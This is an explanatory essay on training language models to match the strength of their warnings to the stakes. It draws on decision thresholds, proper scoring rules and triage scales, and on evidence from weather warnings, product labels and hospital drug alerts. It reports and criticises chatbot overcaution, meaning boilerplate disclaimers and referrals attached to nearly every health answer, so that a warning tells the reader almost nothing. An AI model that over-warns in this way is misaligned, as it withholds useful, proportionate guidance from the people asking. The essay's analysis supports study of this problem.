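# Teaching language models to match the urgency of their warnings to the stakes

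## What it means to grade a warning

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. People ask these chatbots about their health, money and legal troubles, and the answers usually include a caution. Someone with a mild sore throat and someone whose asthma is getting worse despite an inhaler will often both be told to consult a professional. The first person can stay at home and the second should be on the way to hospital, but the same advice doesn't help either of them tell which to do. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* that 97% of the chatbot answers they collected to real patients' questions advised seeing a medical professional.

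Grading a warning means varying its strength with the stakes, from no warning when little can go wrong to "get help now" in an emergency. Doctors, pharmacists and emergency call handlers do this routinely. It is less clear whether developers can train a language model to do it, and much of the confusion comes from the word "caution", which can mean several things.

### Warnings, disclaimers, hedges, referrals and refusals

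A warning is a statement that a specific harm may follow, usually with advice on what to do about it, such as "swelling like this can close your airway, so call an ambulance." A boilerplate disclaimer is a stock caution that appears whatever the case, such as "I am not a doctor." It describes the speaker and gives no information about the reader's situation. A hedge expresses doubt about whether a claim is true, as in "this is possibly a virus." A referral is advice to consult a person or service, with or without a time limit. A refusal withholds what the user asked for.

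One answer can contain several of these, which is why people confuse them. Developers' guidance sometimes treats them as near substitutes. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial topics. The disclaimer may state that the assistant is not a professional "and/or" recommend qualified help when appropriate. A model could satisfy that wording with boilerplate alone, but the accompanying examples set a higher standard. For a user who gets dizzy on standing up, the approved answer explains the likely cause and then recommends a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. This conditional referral tells the user which facts would change the advice. When a user asks whether to buy a certain stock, OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it mostly explains that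 the assistant is not a licensed financial advisor.

Refusals are the easiest of the five to separate from the rest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sorted the responses of 16 models to harmful requests into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by what it delivered, so a model that announced a refusal and then did the task counted as complying. They checked 77 refusals by hand and found no hedging. This shows that declining to help and expressing doubt are separate behaviours, though the result does not carry over to ordinary health questions, because the requests were harmful.

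Hedges and warnings are harder to separate, and some research tools don't distinguish them. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses language models as judges to score other models' answers. The judges must ignore caveats and warnings when deciding whether an answer is a refusal, but when scoring hedging they count caveats together with opposing arguments and statements of uncertainty. Under that definition, a firm warning about a drug interaction could count as a hedge even though it expresses no doubt.

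### Probability, severity and urgency

Suppose an antibiotic gives many patients a mild stomach upset and, very rarely, causes anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can close the airway and kill. If a leaflet simply lists both under "risks", patients can't tell what matters most to them, which is that the stomach upset is likely but trivial while the allergic reaction is unlikely but possibly fatal.

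Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Stakes are severity and probability taken together, for the person affected. The European Union's AI Act builds its definition of "risk" from the same two parts, the probability of a harm and its severity, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out. A common shortcut is to multiply them:

stakes = probability of harm × severity of harm

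Multiplying a harm's probability by its severity is useful but loses information. A remote chance of death and a near-certain nuisance can come out at similar values, yet they call for different wording. The nuisance needs a mention at most, while a rare, potentially fatal reaction needs a conditional warning, such as "if your lips or throat swell, call an ambulance."

The phrase "for the person affected" also matters. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate the safety of chatbot advice on health and personal finance by multiplying the likelihood of harm by its severity. The judge rated each answer once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, chronic illness and little support, the rating for the same advice fell from "safe" (5 out of 7) to "somewhat unsafe"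 (3 out of 7). Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts at scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction is plausible. "Rest and drink fluids" is good advice for most people with a sore throat but poor advice for someone whose immune system is suppressed by chemotherapy.

A warning should also reflect urgency, which is how soon and how firmly someone should act. Urgency depends on whether delay makes the outcome worse, so it can differ from severity. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a study of the consumer health service inside ChatGPT, three physicians classified written cases by how soon the patient needed care. They decided that a patient with a growing mole that might be melanoma, a skin cancer, should see a doctor within weeks. They classified an allergic reaction that was affecting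 the airway as an emergency. Both conditions can be fatal, but a delay of minutes matters for the allergic reaction, while a delay of a few days makes little difference for the mole.

New evidence can also change how urgent a warning should be, even when the severity of the harm stays the same. A patient about to take a first antibiotic tablet needs only one conditional sentence about anaphylaxis, but once their throat begins to swell, they need the strongest possible warning.

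### Doubt about a fact and danger in a situation

People easily mistake certainty about a danger for the size of the danger. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization (WHO), placed processed meat in Group 1, its highest category. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) attributes the widespread alarm that followed largely to a failure to make clear the difference between whether something can cause cancer and how much it raises the chance of cancer. The categories measure the strength of the evidence, not how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure, as WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains. Tobacco is also in Group 1, and scientists are about as sure that it causes cancer as they are that processed meat does. But smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon, as Science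 Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* points out.

In a chatbot's answer, too, how sure the model is and how strongly it should warn are separate matters. A strong warning may be needed whether or not the model is certain. Hives and a closing throat minutes after a bee sting leave little room for doubt, and adding "possibly" would only slow the reader down. Sudden, tearing chest pain may be a rupture in the wall of the main artery or something far less serious, so the model can coherently say, "I cannot tell what this is. Go to an emergency department now." A cold involves little doubt and little danger, and usually needs no warning.

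The two quantities are different but not independent, because doubt about the diagnosis affects the probability of harm. The chest pain is urgent because one of the possible explanations is lethal and nobody has ruled it out. The model should avoid using a hedge in place of a warning. "This could possibly be serious" leaves the reader to guess whether the chance is small, the harm is modest or the model is unsure.

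Cerda-Mardini and colleagues make a related distinction between a forecast's likelihood and its uncertainty. The likelihood is the forecaster's central estimate of how probable an event is, and the uncertainty is how widely other plausible values spread around that estimate. Two doctors may both put the chance of a complication at 5%, but one who has seen thousands of similar patients should state it more firmly than one who has seen a handful.

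Calibration is how closely the probabilities or urgency levels a model states match what turns out to be true. If a model gives each of a hundred patients a 10% chance of serious illness, about ten of them should be seriously ill.

### How a chatbot learns to answer

The usual stages of training don't teach a model to keep doubt, severity and urgency separate unless developers design them to. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. It can then continue almost any text in the style of its sources, from medical leaflets to anxious forum posts, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Next, developers train it on example conversations to imitate answers written by people or other models.

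The next stage, preference training, teaches the chatbot to write answers that human or AI judges prefer. The judges compare two or more answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. People cannot judge every answer the chatbot writes in training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as the judges would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on the judges' choices.

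Developers can also run reinforcement learning against a rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for the asthma question might award points for telling the user to go to an emergency department and deduct points for a vague referral. An AI judge checks the answer against each criterion, and the total score is the reward.

In all of these, the score normally covers the whole answer. A judge that slightly prefers answers with a cautious closing sentence will reward that sentence in both the sore throat answer and the asthma answer, and the model will learn to include it in both. The difference between the cases affects training only if the judge notices it or the rubric lists it.

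In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith reject "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help. They also worry about how blanket rules generalise, arguing that a model taught always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this does not serve the person, might develop a broader trait of protecting itself before meeting the user's needs. They present this as their current understanding and report no experiment on that rule.

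When a model states an explicit probability, developers have a more exact tool. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The best-known example, the Brier score, penalises the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

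q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, so the penalty is smallest when p equals q. The penalty for exaggerating the danger is the same as for playing it down by the same amount. An ordinary preference judgment does not guarantee this.

### A four-level scale of urgency

Rewarding a model for proportionate caution requires an agreed standard for what is proportionate. Medicine comes closest to having one, through triage, which sorts patients by how soon they need care. An urgency level is one step on an ordered scale of how soon and how firmly someone should act. The ChatGPT Health study used four levels, and the right-hand column gives cases that its physicians placed at each.

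| Level | Advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | Sore throat with mild fever |
| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks | Growing mole |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | New chest pain on exertion |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Asthma that keeps worsening despite an inhaler |

Over-warning is giving a higher urgency level than the case deserves, and under-warning is giving a lower one. Health researchers call these over-triage and under-triage. A chatbot that tells the patient with the sore throat to see a doctor within two days has over-warned by two levels. If it gives the asthma patient the same advice, it has under-warned by one level.

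Not every study uses this scale. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used a nearly identical one for mental health, but its level B means an assessment within one week, so the B grades in the two studies are not quite equivalent. Reis and colleagues graded the wording of answers on a five-step scale: no disclaimer, a general disclaimer, a referral if symptoms persist or worsen, a plain referral, and an urgent referral. Their scale tracks how firm the advice is more than when to act on it. "See a doctor this month" and "see a doctor tomorrow" could both fall under the fourth step, although they are B and C on the four-level scale.

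Clinicians sometimes accept more than one level of urgency for the same case. In the ChatGPT Health study's main analysis, 30 of the 60 case descriptions had two acceptable levels, always adjacent. If the physicians would accept C or D, scoring has to count either answer from a model as correct.

Relying on medicine also limits what the measurements can show. Urgency varies in law and personal finance too. Someone who has just wired money to a fraudster should ring the bank within minutes, while a question about fund fees can wait for months. But researchers have no comparably settled scale for those fields, so a model that grades health warnings well may or may not do the same for warnings about an eviction notice.

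### Ranking cases and placing the levels

We can describe the model as giving each case x a seriousness score s(x) and comparing that score with three cut-offs, t₁ < t₂ < t₃. It answers A below t₁, B between t₁ and t₂, C between t₂ and t₃, and D above t₃. A chatbot need not literally work this way, but the description lets us distinguish two kinds of mistake.

Ordering is whether a model ranks more serious cases above less serious ones, for example whether s(asthma) is higher than s(mole), and s(mole) higher than s(sore throat). Threshold placement is where on that ranking the model moves from one urgency level to the next. Suppose a model answers B for the sore throat, C for the mole, and D for both the chest pain and the asthma. It gets only one of the four cases right, but it never puts a case above a more serious one. Raising its cut-offs could fix the errors without teaching it any medicine.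 If another model answers D for the mole and B for the asthma, moving the cut-offs can't correct both answers, because the ranking itself is wrong.

Attaching "consult a professional" to every answer is an extreme case of bad threshold placement, because it puts nearly every case at the same warning level. It also prevents readers from seeing whether the model can distinguish more serious cases from less serious ones.

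Some evidence supports the second possibility. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the 15 chatbots they tested ranked psychiatric cases by urgency in much the same way and differed mainly in where they set their thresholds. They then worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot that shifted its urgency levels without changing the order of the cases. When they applied the rules to freshly worded messages, accuracy rose and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. However, the new messages described the same patients, so the test does not show that the rules would work on unseen cases.

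To match its warnings to the stakes, a model must therefore learn to rank cases correctly and to set its warning levels in the right places. A model that ranks cases incorrectly needs better knowledge or better reasoning about them. If it ranks them correctly but sets the levels in the wrong places, it already has the knowledge, and the reward used to train it to set those levels has to change.

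## Theory: how strong a warning should be

A model that ranks cases correctly still needs cut-offs between warning levels. Where these belong depends on how bad it is to stay silent when harm follows and how bad it is to warn when it does not. Weather forecasters and statisticians have worked out how to set the cut-offs from the severity of these two errors, and their results apply to any ordered scale of warnings, including the four-level medical scale.

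### The threshold for a single warning

Suppose a chatbot has only one warning, "go to the emergency department now", which it can give or withhold. Let p be the probability that the person really needs to go. A missed warning costs m and a needless one costs c. If the chatbot warns, the expected cost is (1 − p)c, because the advice is needless only when there is no emergency. If it stays silent, the expected cost is pm. Warning is the better choice when pm is larger than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

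p > c / (c + m)

The threshold for warning depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a needless warning. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. So a chatbot can be right to send someone to hospital even when it estimates that they are probably fine.

Each cost should cover only what the mistake adds. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) explain this in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* with a classic model in which a person can pay C for protection or risk losing L. A needless warning wastes C. A missed warning costs L − C, because the person would have paid C for protection even with perfect advice. The formula then gives a threshold of C/L. If a wasted evening in an emergency department costs someone $300 and an untreated emergency costs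 $30,000, the chatbot should warn when the probability of an emergency is above 1%.

The probability threshold for issuing a warning can differ from one hazard to the next. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, imagine a riverside town that consults its residents about flood warnings. At three metres the river floods a causeway and causes detours, and residents consider a miss about as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 50%. At four metres the primary school has to close, and they consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 25%. At six metres the water cuts off a third of the town, and they consider a miss four times as bad, so the threshold is lowest, at 20%.

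The formula works only if p is roughly right. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested AI models that return a probability-like score for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to block a message. When they used simple methods to choose a cut-off, errors exceeded the target in roughly half of the settings. When they chose it with a statistical test on separate labelled data, errors exceeded the target in 7.8% of settings. One commercial model's scores were close to the true frequencies on one dataset and far off on another, so a developer can't assume that a model calibrated on one dataset will be calibrated on others.

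### What a reader learns from a warning

How much a reader learns from a warning depends on how much more often it appears in dangerous cases than in safe ones. The likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = (probability of a warning if the case is dangerous) / (probability of a warning if the case is safe)

By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after a warning are the odds beforehand multiplied by the warning's likelihood ratio. Suppose 5% of the people who describe a certain symptom are in danger, and a chatbot warns 90% of them and 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9, so a person who receives the warning has a 32% chance of being in danger. The absence of a warning is also informative, because a person who receives none has only a 0.6% chance of being in danger.

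If the chatbot warns equally often in dangerous and safe cases, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. However true or well phrased the warning is, the reader learns nothing about whether their own case is dangerous. The overall rate of warnings makes no difference, so a chatbot that warned in a random fifth of its answers would be as uninformative as one that warned in all of them.

Reis and colleagues found that 97% of chatbot answers recommended a professional, so a reader can learn very little from the recommendation alone. Suppose again that 5% of askers are in danger and, as the best case, that all of them get the referral. Then about 96.8% of the safe askers must get it too. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so the referral raises the probability that a reader is in danger from 5% to 5.2%. The reader could learn more only from differences in wording or urgency between referrals.

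Weather warnings are an example of an informative warning system. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems that forecast daily rainfall at 110 places in New South Wales over two years. More than 50 mm fell in only 0.7% of cases. Their counts imply that such rain followed 53% of the warnings from an automated system, a likelihood ratio of about 166. It followed 39% of the warnings in the official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand, a ratio of about 97. The official forecast warned about twice as often and caught 66% of the heavy rain, against 44% for the automated system, but each of its warnings was weaker evidence.

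### Separating large hazards from small ones

If a product gets a label whenever its risk exceeds some cut-off, even a well-chosen one, buyers can't tell whether the risk is just above the cut-off or a thousand times higher. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings*, compare this to a village with one alarm for both wolves and puppies. A puppy can bite, so the alarm is never strictly false. But if only 1% of alarms are for wolves, villagers will soon stop running indoors.

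Their main example is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or harm reproduction. For cancer, the duty to warn starts at a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. The risk from smoking is more than 10,000 times greater. For decades the suggested cancer wording was the same whatever the size of the risk, so readers had to guess how large it was. When researchers showed adults this kind of warning on a breakfast cereal, 35% rated the cereal as at least as risky as a pack of cigarettes.

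Robinson and colleagues also count the harm a warning can do. They group people by whether avoiding the product would make them better off and by whether the warning makes them stop using it. The warning benefits only people who should stop and do. People who keep using the product have an extra worry, and people who stop when they should have continued lose the product's benefits. This loss can be large. US agencies advised women who were or might become pregnant to avoid fish high in mercury, although other fish is good for them and their children. In one model that Robinson and colleagues describe, the population would gain 49,000 years of healthy life if those women switched to low-mercury fish, but would lose 41,000 if everybody ate less fish.

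This is a reason to treat c as a real cost when a chatbot sends someone with a sore throat to a doctor. Each extra warning may also draw attention away from the others. Robinson and colleagues give the example of a mother whose rule about puddles makes her child listen slightly less to the rule about looking both ways before crossing the street. They offer this as reasonable speculation, and studies of ignored warnings could show how large the effect is. Even without this effect, there is a case for separating large hazards from small ones, because a reader who pays full attention to every identical label still can't tell which of them matter.

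### Choosing among several levels

A chatbot with several warning levels has to decide which one to use. Taggart and colleagues designed the Fixed Risk Multicategory (FIRM) score for the same problem in tiered weather warnings. It treats each boundary between neighbouring levels as a separate yes-or-no warning and adds up the penalties.

Whoever designs the service gives each boundary a weight, which reflects how much it matters to be on the correct side of it, and chooses one risk parameter, α, between 0 and 1. Every boundary by which a warning falls short adds α times that boundary's weight. Every boundary by which it overshoots adds (1 − α) times the weight. If we number the levels A to D from 0 to 3 and call the weight on the boundary just below level k wₖ, the penalty for issuing level i when the case deserves level j is

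α(wᵢ₊₁ + … + wⱼ) if i is below j

(1 − α)(wⱼ₊₁ + … + wᵢ) if i is above j

and zero if the two match. With α = 0.75, so that a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, and a weight of 1 on each boundary, the penalties on the four-level medical scale are:

| Level issued | Case deserves A | Case deserves B | Case deserves C | Case deserves D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (monitor at home) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
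| B (doctor within weeks) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| C (doctor within 24 to 48 hours) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| D (emergency department now) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

Since m is proportional to α and c to 1 − α, the threshold c/(c + m) equals 1 − α at every boundary. Issuing the highest level whose probability of being reached exceeds 1 − α therefore minimizes the expected penalty.

Suppose someone vaguely describes chest discomfort. The chatbot puts the chance that the case deserves A at 40%, B at 25%, C at 20% and D at 15%. The chance that it deserves at least B is then 60%, at least C 35%, and D 15%. With α = 0.75 the threshold is 25%, so the chatbot should issue C, the highest level whose chance is above the threshold. C also has the lowest expected penalty, at 0.375, compared with 0.825 for A and 0.475 for both B and D.

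The same beliefs lead to different advice when the relative cost of a miss changes:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | α | Threshold | Level to issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.33 | 67% | A |
| Equally bad | 0.50 | 50% | B |
| 3 times as bad | 0.75 | 25% | C |
| 9 times as bad | 0.90 | 10% | D |

So two chatbots can agree completely about a patient and still give different advice without either making a medical mistake. The example also shows the problem with awarding a point only when the model names the exact level. Level A is the most likely, so a model trained to earn that point would tell this person to stay at home despite a 15% chance of an emergency. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that even for a yes-or-no decision, measuring accuracy amounts to assuming that both kinds of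 error are equally bad.

The weights determine how much each kind of mistake adds to the total, and so where better judgement helps most. They don't affect which level is best for a given set of beliefs. In Taggart and Wilke's flood example, the weights are 1, 3 and 10, because a wrong decision at the top boundary means a needless evacuation or a stranded neighbourhood.

On the New South Wales data, the two forecasting systems had almost the same FIRM score, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only about half of the official forecast's. The official forecast would have scored 7% better if it had warned at a stated probability of 34% instead of 25%. Weilnhammer and colleagues found the same kind of error, a misplaced warning threshold, in chatbots.

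Whether every level should have the same threshold is debatable. Taggart and colleagues advise public services to use one threshold, partly because it keeps the rule simple. Very different thresholds can also produce odd results. In one of their examples, the middle of three levels has a 68% chance of being correct, yet the lowest and highest levels tie for the best score. Taggart and Wilke nevertheless let the threshold fall as severity rises, and issue the highest level whose own threshold is met. That seems to suit medicine better, because a missed emergency is probably worse relative to a wasted hospital visit than a missed routine appointment is relative to an unnecessary one.

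Many familiar scores reward worse habits. A forecaster can detect every dangerous event by always warning, and can avoid all false alarms by never warning. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology sets yearly targets for both detection and false alarms in its fire weather warnings. Taggart and colleagues show that a forecaster who is comfortably meeting the detection target late in the year, but has raised too many false alarms, would best meet the targets by warning only when a fire danger is nearly certain. Another common measure, the Gerrity score, rewards a forecaster for warning whenever the probability of an event exceeds its usual frequency. If an event happens one time in a hundred, the forecaster should warn whenever its probability is above 1% to maximise the score, however harmful a false alarm would be.

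The FIRM score avoids this because the designer fixes the penalties in advance. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024) applied it to the forecasts behind a heatwave warning service and compared them with a policy of never warning. For chatbots, a policy of always referring would be an equally useful comparison.

### Scoring probabilities

A developer can also ask the model for the probability of each level, score those probabilities, and choose α later. The score then has to be a proper scoring rule. Let q be the set of probabilities the forecaster believes, r the set it reports, and S(r, i) its penalty when level i turns out to be correct. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, define S as proper if, for every q and r,

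expected S(q, i) ≤ expected S(r, i)

where the forecaster calculates both expectations using q. The rule is strictly proper if any report other than q gives a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such rules also encourage forecasters to make careful assessments.

The Brier score is strictly proper and extends to several levels, but it ignores their order. Suppose a case deserves D. One model puts 25% on D and 75% on C, and another puts 25% on D and 75% on A. Both get a Brier score of 1.125, although the second model thought the patient could probably stay at home. The ranked probability score corrects this. For each boundary k, let Pₖ be the reported probability that the case deserves at least level k, and let oₖ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Then

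ranked probability score = Σₖ (Pₖ − oₖ)²

On the four-level scale, this is the sum of three ordinary Brier scores, for the questions "at least B?", "at least C?" and "D?". The model that favoured C is wrong only about the last question and scores 0.56. The model that favoured A is wrong about all three and scores 1.69. Probability placed further from the correct level is penalised more because it counts as an error on more of the questions.

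This score is closely related to FIRM. Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score measures, up to a constant factor, the average loss from acting on a forecast across all possible cost ratios. The ranked probability score therefore does the same for a whole scale, and equals the equal-weight FIRM score averaged over every value of α, up to the same factor. The ranked probability score treats over-warning and under-warning symmetrically. This suits a score for beliefs, because the threshold can account for the extra harm of a miss afterwards. A developer who keeps scoring beliefs separate from setting the threshold can change α without retraining the model.

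Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, recommends the ranked probability score for grading medical images but objects that, when the middle of three levels is correct, it ranks a forecast of 30%, 40% and 30% above one of 45%, 50% and 5%, even though the second puts more probability on the right answer. Galdran proposes a modified score that reverses this ranking and penalises distant errors more steeply. The modified score has a serious drawback as a training reward. It is no longer proper, so a forecaster who considers all three levels equally likely gets a better expected score by claiming to be certain of the middle one. The original score never rewards such false certainty, and developers have begun to use it in reinforcement learning (Deka, 2026, *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*).

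### Whose costs count

The formulas treat m and c as known, but they differ from person to person. A night in an emergency department is a far greater burden for an uninsured parent without childcare than for a retired neighbour with good insurance. Taggart and colleagues accept that no single policy can maximise the benefit for a varied public. But the ratio of m to c doesn't have to be exact, because personal differences change the advice only when they move someone's threshold across a boundary between levels. In the chest discomfort example, C is the best level for any threshold between 15% and 35%, which covers everyone for whom a miss is between about 1.9 and 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

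Developers can also score a model over a range of assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Flores and colleagues derive a version of the Brier score that averages only over plausible thresholds. Thresholds from 5% to 20%, for instance, correspond to a miss being 19 to 4 times as bad as a false alarm. This version addresses medical statisticians' complaint that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to assumptions no clinician would accept.

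A harder problem is that a chatbot rarely knows who is asking, which affects the probability as well as the costs. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026), which deals with cut-offs for blood tests, expresses the best cut-off as a likelihood ratio. In the notation used here, the chatbot should warn when the likelihood ratio of the symptoms exceeds

(c / m) × (share of askers who are safe / share who are in danger)

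Suppose failing to warn someone in danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If one user in a hundred is in danger, a warning is justified only when the symptoms described are more than 11 times as common among people in danger as among the rest. If one in ten is in danger, any symptom that is more common among people in danger is enough. The same message can therefore warrant a warning on a hospital's website but not in a general-purpose chatbot.

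Basing a warning on the average risk across unknown askers can also leave it too weak for a minority. Suppose one person in fifty who reports a sore throat and fever has a suppressed immune system and a 30% chance of serious illness, while everyone else has a 1% chance. The average is 1.6%, so if the threshold for an urgent warning is 10%, a single answer for everyone would omit the warning that the minority needs. The chatbot could ask about immune problems to separate the two groups. It could also add a conditional sentence, such as "if you are having chemotherapy, call your cancer team today," which gives each group the right level of warning even if the chatbot doesn't know which one the reader belongs to.

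Finally, choosing the cost ratio is a value judgement that medical data cannot settle. Taggart and Wilke leave the choice to the community that will receive the warnings. Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, leave it to experts in the field, and in one of their examples underrating a disease counts as twice as bad as overrating it by the same number of grades. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) cautions that standard methods for judging a model across many thresholds can assume unsuitable costs, and recommends basing the costs on the specific clinical situation.

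Developers choose a ratio even when they don't state one. Rewarding exact matches on a yes-or-no warning sets it at one to one, and attaching a referral to every answer makes sense only if needless referrals have no downside. Developers also can't reliably infer the ratio by counting a finished system's errors. Taggart and colleagues show that a perfectly calibrated system that weighs both errors equally will usually miss more rare events than it falsely predicts. Adjusting such a system until the two counts matched would make its warnings worse.

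## How people respond to graded and repeated warnings

Well-placed thresholds are only useful if a stronger warning gets a stronger response. People have to recognise that two levels differ and then act on the difference, even after earlier warnings have turned out to be needless. Most of the evidence comes from product labels, hospital software and tornado warnings. Research on chatbots has also found that users often fail to take in correct advice.

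### Telling the levels apart

Safety signs in the United States grade hazards with signal words. Under American National Standards Institute standards, DANGER marks the most serious hazards, followed by WARNING and then CAUTION. Jarrard, Simpson and Wogalter (1994), in *Influence of warning label words on perceived hazard level*, tested how the words on a label affected how hazardous a product seemed. People saw a clear difference between NOTE and DANGER but no significant difference between CAUTION and WARNING. Any signal word made a product seem more hazardous than no signal word, but adding an icon had no effect.

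Other researchers have also found that people don't reliably see WARNING as more severe than CAUTION. Jensen and McCammack (2004), in *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, had 59 college students rate five words for severity. DEADLY came first and DANGER second, WARNING and CAUTION tied for third, and NOTICE came last. *Hazard Level Perceptions of Current and Proposed Warning Sign and Label Panels* tested complete sign designs, including colours. It confirmed that people see DANGER as the most hazardous of the standard words, but did not fully confirm that they see WARNING as worse than CAUTION.

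A chatbot that relied on similar wording, such as "be careful" and "be very careful", would probably have the same trouble. The four-level medical scale has an advantage because its levels include a time. Even someone who has never seen the scale knows that "within the next few weeks" and "within 24 to 48 hours" mean different things. That should make levels B and C easier to tell apart than CAUTION and WARNING, although the signal-word experiments did not test deadlines.

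Ratings of labels also don't show what people will do. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment that varied the level of threat and the prominence of computer security warnings. With prominent warnings, the rate at which people protected themselves by declining rose by 21% between low and high threat. With less prominent warnings it rose by 17%, and the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. So people responded to the level of threat even when the warnings were less prominent. This is encouraging for chatbots, which mostly use plain text, but even the less prominent warnings may have been fairly noticeable.

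### Tiered drug alerts

Hospital prescribing software alerts prescribers when a new order would combine drugs that interact badly. The prescriber can accept the alert by dropping one of the drugs, or override it. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared a year of alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same checking service. Only one hospital's software displayed alerts differently according to their severity. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers accepted 29% at that hospital and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%.

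The 100% acceptance rate for the most severe alerts is weak evidence that the warnings persuaded anyone. The tiered hospital used a "hard stop" for those alerts, so the software did not let anyone order both drugs. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence because prescribers had a choice. They accepted 29% of these alerts at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other, although the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

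In 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial system and gave up its hard stops, which had blocked the most dangerous drug combinations. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared outpatient prescribing in the six months before and after the switch. The old software also required a reason before it allowed a moderately risky combination, and showed minor interactions in a line of text at the top of the screen. In the new system, every alert interrupted the prescriber, who could dismiss a whole batch with one click, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label.

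| Setting | How alerts differed by severity | Most severe alerts accepted | Moderate alerts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paterno and colleagues, tiered hospital | Different displays, with a hard stop for the most severe | 100% | 29% |
| Paterno and colleagues, other hospital | No difference | 34% | 10% |
| Wright and colleagues, old software | Hard stop, required reason or passive text | 100% | 29.3% |
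| Wright and colleagues, new software | Colour, icon and label | 8.4% | 7.5% |

In the new system, prescribers accepted the most severe alerts hardly more often than the moderate ones. Overall acceptance fell partly because the new list of interactions was longer and included more trivial ones. But acceptance also fell for pairs of drugs that triggered alerts in both systems. For example, prescribers accepted 29.6% of alerts about combining the antidepressant citalopram with omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, before the switch and 8.9% after it. The new system also showed alerts later, when the doctor was signing the orders and had already done most of the work, whereas the old software showed them when the doctor chose a drug. Wright and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall came from weaker tiering.

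A chatbot can only write, so it has no equivalent of a hard stop. Its warning levels are closer to the new system's colours and labels than to the old system's barriers. This is a reason not to expect better wording alone to match the tiered hospitals' acceptance rates. The closest a chatbot can come to demanding a reason is to ask a direct question, such as "Can someone drive you to hospital now?"

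### Whether minor warnings drown out serious ones

Robinson and colleagues suggested that each extra warning may take some attention away from the others. Two hospitals provided a rough test of this when they switched off their less serious alerts. In March 2016 Brigham and Women's hid the lowest tier, which halved the number of interaction alerts that interrupted prescribers. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%.

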